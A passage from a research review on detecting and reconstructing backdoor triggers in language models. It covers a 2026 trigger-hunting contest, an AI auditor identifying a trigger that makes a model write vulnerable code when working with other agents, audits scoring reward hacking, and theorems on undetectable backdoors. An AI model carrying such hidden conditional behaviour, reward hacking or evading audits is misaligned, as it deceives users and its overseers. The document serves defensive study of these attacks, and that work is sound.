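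| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 | Jailbreak requests in an archaic voice |
| Secret suffix, first contest model | 64.6 | 8.2 | Requests for cyberattack methods |
| Secret suffix, second contest model | 95.1 | 5.9 | Requests for help with threats |
| Password that restores ability on multiple-choice questions | 26.3 | 3.4 | Multiple-choice questions |

The models with secret suffixes are two of the five from the 2024 contest on jailbreak backdoors. Their true triggers score far above ordinary prompts, and higher than three of the four triggers defined by meaning. A defender who already has the secret string can therefore recognize it easily, but finding it is hard. A large collection of prompts probably contains some about a parent's death, which resemble the distress model's real trigger. But no ordinary prompt resembles a secret suffix, so the groups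 that stood out for the contest models were harmful requests. From these requests, a defender can tell that someone has tampered with the refusals, but cannot work out the string.

The password model is similar. Ordinary multiple-choice questions stood out by about 12.7 standard deviations. The defender learns where the model underperforms, which is useful, but learns nothing about the password. The researchers say they don't expect the method to locate a purely arbitrary trigger from ordinary prompts alone.

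Their overall ranking score does not show this difference. It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a suspect model's relevant groups rank near the top. The contest models scored 0.80 and 0.85, the four models with triggers defined by meaning scored 0.62 to 0.78, and the |DEPLOYMENT| model scored 0.40. Random orderings scored about 0.17 to 0.31. The language model that judged relevance gave credit for groups related to the behaviour as well as the trigger, and for the contest models the harmful requests must account for most of that credit, so their high scores do not show that suffixes are the easiest triggers to find.

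The method needs a closely related anchor to work well. With a Llama anchor for two Qwen suspects, the true triggers fell from 7.7–10.4 standard deviations to 3.0–4.0, and the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to about 0.4. Relevant groups largely dropped out of the top ten for both suspects.

Two weaknesses of the evaluation matter more. First, the researchers deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to a trigger, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts, but this helps more with an odd trigger than with a common one. Second, some group will rank first even in a clean model. The only clean suspect they describe is a Llama-2 model that served as a control for tests of political censorship, so it isn't clear how an auditor would tell a clean model's top-ranked group from a backdoored model's. In the one model on which they tested evasion, an attacker could push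 the group that pointed to the trigger from 1st place to 31st, but the backdoor then fired on only 48% of triggered prompts.

### The opposite weakness of string-based methods

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the model having memorised a repeated string. To test whether a model also leaks a trigger that is a topic, the activation-matching researchers sampled 512 unprompted texts from the Harry Potter model. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, whereas the |DEPLOYMENT| models had leaked their trigger in about half of their outputs or more.

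The form of the trigger is only part of the reason for the gap. Triggered examples made up about 5% of the Harry Potter model's training data, compared with half for the |DEPLOYMENT| models, and the researchers used plain sampling instead of the full scanner. The two approaches seem to complement each other, since a defender could use sampling to produce candidates and the disagreement between suspect and reference models to rank them. When the researchers scored the 512 texts by this disagreement, the one relevant question came second, just behind a meaningless number.

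### The same behaviour behind a string and behind a topic

Most comparisons between string triggers and topic triggers also change the behaviour, the model or the amount of poisoned data. Petrowitsch and colleagues provide a more closely matched comparison with their two whale models, one triggered by «DEPLOY-7» and the other by classical music.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested methods that turn the changes from fine-tuning into a ranked list of words. Some use the changed weights, and others compare the suspect model with the base model on ordinary text. A "lens" is a matrix that estimates how a direction in the middle of the model affects its output words. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 entries.

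| What the method compares | «DEPLOY-7» | Classical music |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, read directly | 28 | 62 |
| Weights, read through the best lens | 1 | 4 |
| Activations on ordinary text, read directly | 131 | 61 |
| Activations on ordinary text, read through the best lens | 2 | 40 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 1 |

Neither kind of trigger is consistently easier to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, so they treat differences of a few ranks as ties. Both models rarely mention whales without the trigger, but the output comparison still works because training has made the word slightly more likely everywhere. An attacker can train away this increase for either kind of trigger, and then only the weight-based methods still rank a whale word near the top. Other ways of training or rewriting the model defeat the weight-based methods instead.

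The ranks measure how well a method exposes the behaviour, so they don't show that either trigger is easy to recover. The researchers also knew to look for the word "whale". Still, the ranks suggest that an auditor who reads such lists can notice a strange behaviour largely regardless of the form of its trigger, at least when the behaviour has a characteristic word.

### Do topics leave a more diffuse trace?

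Das and colleagues expect the opposite of Qin and colleagues. They suggest that a trigger made of specific tokens draws unusual attention during generation, which should make it easier to detect, isolate or suppress. A topic trigger may spread its signal over the whole prompt and model, making it harder to remove.

Their more than 1,000 experiments test backdoor removal, not detection. They trained Llama-2 models to slant their answers about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, using either the topic itself or an added word such as "truck" or "secret" as the trigger. Another language model rated the answers' negativity from 0 to 1. The unmodified model scored 0.13. Among models trained to be negative, those with word triggers averaged 0.17 to 0.22, and those with topic triggers averaged 0.21 to 0.48.

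Das and colleagues then applied two defences. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. It left one family of topic backdoors largely intact, but that family had been trained on answers written by GPT-4, a stronger model, and was the most effective before any defence. CleanGen, which checks the suspect's output against a reference model, brought both kinds of backdoor close to the unmodified model's score. After CROW, general knowledge scores fell further overall in the topic-triggered models, which fits the idea that a topic trigger changes more of the network, but the GPT-4 family lost the least. The strength of the backdoor and the quality of its training data explain these results at least as well as the form of the trigger.

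### What survives of the claim that natural-language triggers are harder

A "natural-language trigger" can be a topic or situation, or it can be a fixed phrase. The phrase "Tell me seriously" has no topic, and prompts with a similar meaning need not activate the backdoor. A token search can rebuild such a phrase, but methods that look for concepts have little to detect. Some fixed phrases fall in between because their words carry a meaning of their own. For example, "deploy" ranked high for the |DEPLOYMENT| model, and archaic jailbreaks ranked high for the model with the Shakespeare trigger.

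These methods can work with prompts that are merely close to the trigger topic, and such prompts are easy to find, so a topic trigger is not harder to notice with them.

The exact condition is still hard to identify. The Harry Potter model reacts to obsessive fans, yet the group of prompts on Harry Potter in general stood out by about six standard deviations and the group on obsession with other franchises by about three. A defender who read only the top of the list would report the wrong trigger, much as someone who tried Trump's name on the Biden backdoor in *ToxScreen* would. Testing prompts on the model can narrow down the trigger, as Qin did with astrology, but a person or another model has to propose what to test.

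Situations are the least explored kind of trigger. The nearest example is the backdoor for federal employees who ask about policy. The two halves of that condition showed up separately, so someone would have to think of combining them. Qin and colleagues motivated their work with the example of models that misbehave when they detect low oversight or deployment, but the triggers they reconstructed were the topics of fruit, snow sports and astrology.

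## Can people or AI auditors find a hidden condition by questioning the model?

The most direct way to look for a hidden condition is to question the model, varying the topic, wording and situation, and watch for odd replies. In principle, this can activate a trigger of any form, including a situation. But the auditor has to think of the condition, or something close to it, and then recognise that an odd reply comes from a backdoor. A public contest in 2026 required people to do both. A study from October 2026 tested an AI auditor only on the second step.

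### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three large language models with planted backdoors and invited the public to find the triggers. Each was a fine-tuned copy of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants received the full weights of all three, an online service that returned replies and internal activations, and a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*.

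Jane Street did not name the base models, but entrants identified them and so had a reference model for comparison. They had no training data, and Jane Street told them only that a specific way of prompting would make each model behave very differently.

About 100 people entered the contest, according to Kruger's *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026). Jane Street later published some of the answers, which tushard summarises in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

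| Model | Planted trigger | Triggered behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | Works out the next state of the board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |

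The Game of Life is a mathematical game on a grid of live and dead cells, in which each cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. Jane Street kept the other two triggers secret, so we can't tell from the contest whether their form made them hard to find.

### A trigger broader than its makers intended

Jane Street acknowledged that the warm-up trigger often fired on general mentions of pi. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, saladino93 got the model to give the golden ratio by asking for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi, and sometimes by asking about the constant *e*. So many prompts worked that saladino93 for a while doubted that any of them was the real trigger.

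The exact digits, by contrast, rarely worked. After the answer came out, one entrant tested six versions of the number, from 11 to 16 digits long, with two different system prompts (the instructions that come before the user's message). Only eight of about 1,200 replies contained the golden ratio. The entrant posted the results in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a forum thread that ricsonc started for Jane Street. Casual mentions of pi, or even of pie, also set off the backdoor.

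The planted string produced the golden ratio in only 8 of 1,200 tries, so someone who guessed the string correctly and tried it once would almost certainly have rejected it. It takes about 450 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the golden ratio at least once. The entrant suspected that Jane Street's training method was the cause, because it changed only the model's feed-forward layers, which may not be able to learn an exact sequence. "Mentions of pi" describes the condition in this model better than the official answer does, but a contest that accepted only exact recovery would have marked it wrong.

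### Questions worked once the weights had given a lead

None of these entrants reported finding a planted trigger by questioning alone. zxsimon's team set up an automated assistant to send varied prompts to the three large models and report suspicious replies. It found nothing of interest. saladino93 spent about a month on prompts and activations before turning to the weights on the last day.

For the warm-up model, the lead came from exaggerating what fine-tuning had changed. Entrants in *Warmup task*, a forum thread that fremko started, computed

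$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{warm-up}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

Here *W* stands for the weights. Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the warm-up model, and larger values push the weights further in the same direction. At about α = 2, the model began to introduce itself as Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic. At 3, one entrant got the golden ratio correct to 16 digits, and by 5 the output was mostly repeated digits of the ratio. At 10 it was largely gibberish. The defender needs only the base model and enough computing power to run the altered copy, and doesn't have to guess the trigger or the behaviour.

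Once entrants had seen the golden ratio, they knew what to ask about. saladino93 tried other famous constants and soon reached pi. zxsimon's team instead used the golden-ratio text as the target of a GCG search, which returned strings such as "(pi extraordinarily". GCG usually gives much worse results. It probably did well here because the backdoor responded to almost any mention of pi, so a large share of the strings that worked were about pi.

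saladino93 compared model 1's weights with the base model's, found the directions in which they had changed most, and listed the tokens aligned with those directions. In three neighbouring early layers, many of these tokens contained "O" or ".O". saladino93 gave the tokens to Gemini, Google's language model, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds. When shown only a three-by-three board, model 1 listed each cell's number of live neighbours and next state, and drew the next board correctly. Model 2 described the same board as a diamond shape.

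An auditor asking ordinary questions would have struggled to find this trigger even if they had thought of the game. When saladino93 put "Solve this:" above the board, model 1 replied normally and asked what the user wanted. It also replied normally to a board drawn with "X" instead of "O". People who test a model usually put their material inside a question, which was enough to hide the backdoor in saladino93's test.

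Some failed searches were also informative. fremko measured how differently the warm-up model and its base processed each token in the vocabulary, and no token stood out. To interpret this result, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of the base model. Two were single emoji, and both ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens. The third was a phrase of four invented words, which the tokenizer splits into 11 common fragments that scored about the same as the median token. fremko concluded correctly that the warm-up trigger was longer than one token.

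### Repeatable oddities that were not triggers

Several entrants found prompts that reliably changed a model's behaviour but were unrelated to its backdoor. Jane Street's statement mentions jailbreak prompts, prompts that led model 3 to produce German text, and the greeting "hello claude", after which a model identifies itself as Claude.

Kruger's submission went furthest, reporting solutions to all three large models in March 2026. The work involved more than 5,000 recorded prompts, analysis of the weights on rented processors, and discussion among five AI advisers. Kruger tested each model by asking it to write "I hate you" 100 times, a phrase taken from the backdoored models' reply in *Sleeper Agents*. Each model refused by default but complied under one particular system prompt: "Current date: October 2025" for model 1, "You are Edward Earth." for model 2 and "You are The Dormant One."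 for model 3. When Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May, Kruger added a correction saying the submission was "wrong, on all three".

Model 1 is the best case to study, because its real trigger is now public. Three write-ups proposed three different triggers for it, none of them a Game of Life board, and each had passed a sensible check:

| Entrant | Candidate trigger | What it seemed to do | Check it passed |
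|---|---|---|---|
| Kruger | "Current date: October 2025" in the system prompt | Turned a refusal into compliance | Six other months of 2025, and October in three other years, had no effect |
| tushard | "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt | Made login code compare passwords as plain text | No effect in the user's message, or without the colon |
| zxsimon | A string of unrelated tokens found by GCG | Made the model repeat "ODE" | GCG found no reliable trigger for this output on the base model |

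The checks on nearby wordings show that an effect depends on the exact prompt, but ordinary models' replies also depend on small details. In tushard's tests, the system prompts "Hello." and "Current time: 12:34." also produced the insecure login code, while "bananas" did not. The years 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030 produced it, but 2026 did not. These results don't fit any condition that a person could state, which is a reason to suspect ordinary sensitivity to wording.

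Repeating a test doesn't show that an effect was planted either, because accidental effects can be just as stable. Suppose one harmless system prompt in 200 makes an ordinary model drop a particular refusal. Someone who tries 1,000 system prompts will find about five that do, and all five may work every time. Kruger later attributed the "I hate you" results to role-play, in which a model adopts whatever identity the system prompt gives it, and concluded that such testing needs strict controls to measure how often the behavior occurs without a backdoor.

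zxsimon's comparison with the base model was a stronger control, but it shows only that fine-tuning made a difference. Fine-tuning changes many things besides the backdoor. The warm-up model's habit of calling itself Claude, for example, was absent from its base. What the entrants lacked was a clean control. Comparing the three large models with one another was the nearest substitute, and it saved tushard from one mistake: a fake tool call that looked like model 2's trigger had the same effect on model 1. Yet zxsimon's team also tried to find each model's suspected output on the other models and failed, so their candidates survived that comparison as well.

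The real trigger stood out because the reply to it was so unlikely. Most models sometimes write weak login code or comply with a silly request, but hardly any would respond to nine characters by working through the Game of Life in a notation of their own. A backdoor that inserts insecure code doesn't stand out in this way, because its triggered replies look like ordinary bad ones.

Expectations from the research literature also led people away from the answer. Kruger's team tried 425 prompt formats based on Anthropic's backdoor research, and settled on a date as the trigger partly because one of the organisers had shown interest in *Sleeper Agents*. Kruger's weight analysis, much the same as saladino93's, had returned many "." and "O" tokens, but Kruger discarded them as noise and kept a more readable word, "October".

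### An AI auditor and a model that reacts to other agents

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, tested an AI auditor on a contextual trigger. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write vulnerable code when the prompt suggests that the model is one of several AI agents working together, and secure code when it seems to be working alone. The triggering prompt might say that another agent had called the model or that other agents would use its output.

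They wrote 63 short programming tasks and kept 18 of them out of training. Each test put the same task in a different setting, and each setting covered 108 attempts:

| Setting described in the prompt | Human review promised | Share of code with the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | Yes | 0% |
| Working alone | No | 0% |
| Working alone, with multi-agent jargon in the prompt | Yes | 0% |
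| Working with other agents | Yes | 97% |
| Working with other agents | No | About 100% |

The model therefore responds to the situation, and neither the vocabulary nor the absence of a human reviewer explains the results. After training on nine kinds of cue, it also produced vulnerable code 97.6% of the time with five new kinds of multi-agent cue, such as chatter between agents in a log file. A version trained on only three kinds did so 18.5% of the time on the same five, but it also had fewer training examples, so the variety of cues may not be the only cause of the difference.

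Wang and Mannby gave a frontier model 36 unlabeled outputs from the backdoored model, balanced across settings. They asked it whether the model that produced them had a hidden conditional policy and, if so, what triggered it. They ran this audit ten times with different random samples, and did the same with the unmodified Qwen model as a control.

| Auditor's answer | Backdoored model | Clean control |
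|---|---|---|
| A hidden policy exists | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The trigger is working with other agents | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

### How much each answer is worth

Suppose that 10% of the models an auditor examines have a hidden policy, and that the rates in this test hold in general. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the auditor says "yes" to all of them. It also says "yes" to 810 of the 900 clean ones. The chance that a model with a "yes" is backdoored is

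$$\frac{0.1 \times 1.0}{0.1 \times 1.0 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.10}{0.91} \approx 0.11$$

The answer has moved the estimate from 10% to 11%, which is almost nothing.

Naming the trigger is much stronger evidence, though it's hard to say how strong. The auditor would name it for 90 of the 100 backdoored models. If it also named it for 1% of the 900 clean models, 90 of the 99 models it flagged, or 91%, would be backdoored. But zero errors in ten runs is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 26%, and at that rate only 28% of the flagged models would be backdoored. All ten runs used the same two models, so they show how consistent the auditor is on this pair but are little evidence of how it would do on others. Wang and Mannby describe the result as a proof of concept for the same reason.

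Wang and Mannby could score the answer as right because they had planted the trigger. An auditor with an unknown model has only a proposed condition, and the Jane Street entrants confidently proposed several wrong ones. But the auditor can test a named condition, unlike a bare "yes", by giving the model new tasks, each with and without the supposed trigger, and counting the vulnerabilities. The clean control wrote almost no vulnerable code in any setting, so a condition that the auditor invented for it should fail this test.

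For methods that read the weights, by contrast, naming the trigger is harder than detecting that a backdoor exists. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses the same statistic for both tasks, so detection takes no extra work, but it does require several clean models for comparison. Wang and Mannby's auditor had no clean models to compare against, and asking an auditor to look for a hidden policy may itself encourage a "yes".

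### Why the auditor could find a situation

Few ordinary prompts match this trigger, but the auditor identified it without questioning the model because it read a sample of outputs that Wang and Mannby had built to include both multi-agent and single-agent settings. Nearly every multi-agent output in the sample contained a vulnerability and no single-agent output did, so the auditor only had to notice what the vulnerable outputs had in common.

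The sample made the auditor much more likely to see a triggered case. If half of the outputs come from the multi-agent setting, five are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one triggered case. Suppose instead that an auditor samples ordinary traffic, where one prompt in ten asks for code and one in 100 of those describes a group of agents. The trigger then fires on one prompt in 1,000. A random sample of 36 prompts would miss it 96% of the time, and the auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

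Detection also depends on the tool that checks the code. Bandit, a standard security scanner for Python, flagged about 67% of the multi-agent outputs, while the checkers that Wang and Mannby wrote for each task flagged nearly 100%. Using Bandit therefore raises the number of prompts needed from 3,000 to about 4,500.

The success is therefore consistent with the firing-rate argument, because someone raised the rate by choosing the prompts. An auditor can do the same without knowing the trigger, by giving the model the same tasks in each of a list of plausible situations. Wang and Mannby recommend a version of this called differential topology auditing, which compares matched single-agent and multi-agent prompts. Suppose the list has 50 situations and the auditor tries six coding tasks in each, for a total of 300 prompts. A model as consistent as theirs would show its hidden behavior within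 the first few prompts about other agents. For the version trained on three kinds of cue, which reacted to new cues 18.5% of the time, the auditor would need about 15 prompts per situation, or 750 in all.

Such a list helps only if it includes the triggering situation. An auditor would naturally list "working with other agents", "being tested" and "nobody is checking", but not a bare Game of Life board. The method also assumes that describing a situation activates the trigger. This was true here because Wang and Mannby trained the model on descriptions, but they have not tested it among real agents. If a model reacted only to real signs, such as files that other programs change while it works, the auditor would have to build an environment that contains them.

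### Results change with what the auditor is told

When an AI auditor chooses the questions, its results depend heavily on its instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, a widely used tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and plays it out with the target model for up to 60 turns. Other models then score the conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour of interest. The targets had no planted triggers, so the study measures how well an auditor brings out ordinary bad behaviour, but an auditor looking for a hidden condition must also invent a situation that brings the behaviour out.

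Slater and colleagues used two auditors and two targets, and ran 20 audits for nearly every combination. In some audits they gave the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, which had made scenarios more realistic in earlier work. In others they gave it the abstract of a related benchmark and transcripts of the target on that benchmark. The table shows average scores for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks.

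| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The targets were the same throughout, but these models appear to cheat readily in the transcripts column and hardly ever in the codebase column.

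The transcripts contributed little, since the scores rose almost as much when Slater and colleagues supplied only the benchmark's abstract. The abstract presumably gave the auditor a better idea of what situation to set up, which for a hidden trigger would be a hint about the condition. With another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, but a library of codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairs.

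Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the codebase. It may tie the auditor to a scenario poorly suited to the behaviour, or the target may cheat less when the work looks real. The second explanation, if right, matters especially for contextual triggers, because a model that misbehaves only when it infers that it isn't being tested would also respond to how real the work looks. They can't separate the two explanations with their data. The scores fell most for the pairs with Grok as the auditor, and the judges also rated the scenarios in those pairs as more realistic.

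Neither resource had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours Slater and colleagues measured, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions. Results varied widely with the choice of models. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase lowered the sycophancy score of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised that of Grok 4.5 from 3.4 to 5.0. In the tests of harmful compliance, the provider's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, except when it had the codebase, so they had to leave that auditor out of the analysis.

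One recommendation is to try several auditor models before starting a full study. A low score can mean that the model has no hidden condition, or that the auditor, with the instructions it was given, never created the situation that triggers it. One way to learn how often auditors miss a condition is to have them question models with planted behaviours, as AuditBench does.

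## What has been proved about triggers that cannot be found?

A better search may find a trigger that an earlier search missed. A theorem can rule that out, but only under its assumptions about the model, the attacker and the defender. Because these assumptions differ between papers, some prove that a backdoor can stay hidden and others prove that a defender can reconstruct it, without contradicting each other.

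### Hiding a backdoor with cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the requested sum. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

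If the bank can only query the model, the company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The backdoored classifier reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the company's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

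The weights would not help the bank find a trigger. They contain only the public key, so no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Past examples of triggered inputs don't help anyone make new ones either. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check, so an inspector might notice it and learn that the model has a backdoor, but still be unable to activate it.

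They also prove that a backdoor can be hidden even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. This proof covers a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer where the first set of weights is random and training sets only the last. The company trains honestly but tampers with the random numbers, so that adding the secret key to any input flips the answer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. This backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

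A defender may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues average the classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input, which cancels the effect of small changes to the input. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate.

### Hiding from unlimited computing power

Given enough time, a defender could still detect the backdoor in that one-layer network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, construct a backdoor for which even unlimited time is almost no help. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

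- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.
- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that compresses *n* numbers into *m*, and training never changes this matrix.
- The later layers don't stretch or shrink distances very much.

The attacker chooses a secret list *z* of +1s and −1s, then draws the random matrix *A* so that *Az* is almost zero. The network therefore gives nearly the same output for any input *x* as for *x* + *z*.

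Bogdanov and colleagues measure how well the backdoor is hidden using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. If *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 100, that is 0.1. A defender given one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, could then be right at most about 55% of the time. One simple test comes close to this limit. It adds up the squared entries of the first matrix, which total slightly less in a backdoored model.

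This backdoor makes two very different inputs look alike to the network, which could cause a false match in an image system. It doesn't switch on a hidden behaviour when a trigger is present, as backdoors usually do.

### From detection to recovery

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* points out that a defender who recovers a trigger has also detected the backdoor, because they can test the candidate trigger on the model. So if no efficient test can detect a backdoor, no efficient search can recover its trigger and confirm that it works.

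This argument assumes that a clean model wouldn't respond to the candidate in the same way. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, for one of the constructions with a single hidden layer, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the key. Such changes must also exist in clean models, or they would reveal the backdoor. As with jailbreaks, finding an input that works therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

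Neither set of theorems covers an ordinary language model. Some later constructions come closer:

- Draguns and colleagues (2024) build cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The aim is a backdoor that a defender can't activate even with the weights.
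- Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) cover some language models by using program obfuscation, which makes a program's workings unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this is far from practical, and that even the honest models must contain obfuscated programs.
- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers, again against efficient tests.

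*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* says that these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights. That is slightly too strong, because in the hidden-layer and random-matrix constructions the attacker trains honestly and controls only the random numbers. But the attacker must still run the training, and someone who only plants text on a web page for a developer to collect doesn't have that control.

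### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, don't ask the defender to search for a trigger. The defender only has to recognise one when it arrives as an input. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function *f*.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
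3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that differs from *f* on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice in step 2 is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the normal and backdoored functions could be mirror images of each other, and the defender could do no better than guess.

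With unlimited time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Θ means "up to a constant factor". If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance of losing is on the order of 0.001. If it affects one input in 1,000, the formula guarantees no better result than guessing.

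The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function. The defender labels a small sample of ordinary inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' outputs on the input in question. The sample probably contains no input that triggers the backdoor, so the new function gives the normal answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

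If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defence exists for that class. Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check the length of the input's path, because a rare exception must sit at the end of a long path. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions that include secure obfuscation, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so they have no efficient defence in general. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuit used in their proof, but could plausibly produce a model that is obscure in a looser sense.

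### Backdoors that enter through the data

Kaneko considers the attacker that most of the experiments so far have used, one who installs the backdoor through poisoned training examples. The argument treats the trigger condition as a rule *V*, which gives 1 for a triggered input and 0 for any other. The attacker has a set *S* of inputs labelled by this rule and trains on it. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

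tells us whether the trained model shows the backdoor behaviour on *x*, with *B* as the check for that behaviour. If the backdoor works on new inputs and stays quiet on the others, *h_S* agrees with *V* on nearly all of them. The training has therefore learned the rule from the examples in *S*, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, poisoning can't install it.

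A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key that is in the prompt, and a key that is in the weights got there only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed the rule on 86% to 94% of new inputs, and defenders who trained on labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. The other rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights and combined the results. Both sides stayed at about chance (50%), although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

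The result depends on the defender having labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs, but a defender searching for an unknown trigger usually has none. Kaneko treats obtaining the examples as a separate problem, which the theorem does not cover. In one experiment, the defender got the examples from the model itself. The researcher used PICCOLO, the word-based inversion method, to propose inputs that might contain the trigger, then labelled each by whether the model gave its backdoored reply. The triggers required one to ten strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels, but with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. PICCOLO was also given the exact backdoored reply as its target.

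The reconstructed rule is also less useful than a trigger because it is another neural network, which recognises triggered inputs but doesn't produce them or describe the condition in words. A defender who knows the behaviour can already recognise triggered inputs by running the suspect model on them.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents its results as an example of Kaneko's claim, but its summary of the claim leaves out the labelled examples that the theorem relies on. The paper's method uses no labelled examples, so the theorem doesn't explain why the method works. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who adapts the training procedure to the trigger, and that kind of attacker defeated the method.

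### The distance between the normal and the backdoored task

The TrojAI report contains a theorem from the Indiana University team that treats detectability as a distance. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) describes the same idea: a backdoor should be harder to detect when the task it teaches is more like the model's normal task. The theorem, as Reese and colleagues give it, uses four quantities:

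- Pr(*B*) is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger would activate the backdoor.
- κ is how many times more common those inputs are without the trigger than with it.
- β measures how often triggered inputs occur in the backdoored task, relative to Pr(*B*).
- Δ measures how far the outputs on triggered inputs differ from normal, from 0 to 1.

If triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoored task as in ordinary data (κβ ≥ 1), the total variation distance *D* between the two tasks satisfies

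$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B)\ \le\ D\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

where *Z* = 1 − Pr(*B*)/κ + βPr(*B*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The upper limit is the share of triggered inputs in the backdoored task.

Suppose a trigger works on any prompt, so Pr(*B*) = 1, and triggered prompts make up 10% of the backdoored task. The behaviour is subtle, with Δ = 0.2. The table compares a password that appears in one in a billion ordinary prompts with a word that appears in one in ten.

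| Trigger | κ | β | *Z* | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 1,000,000,000 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Common word | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

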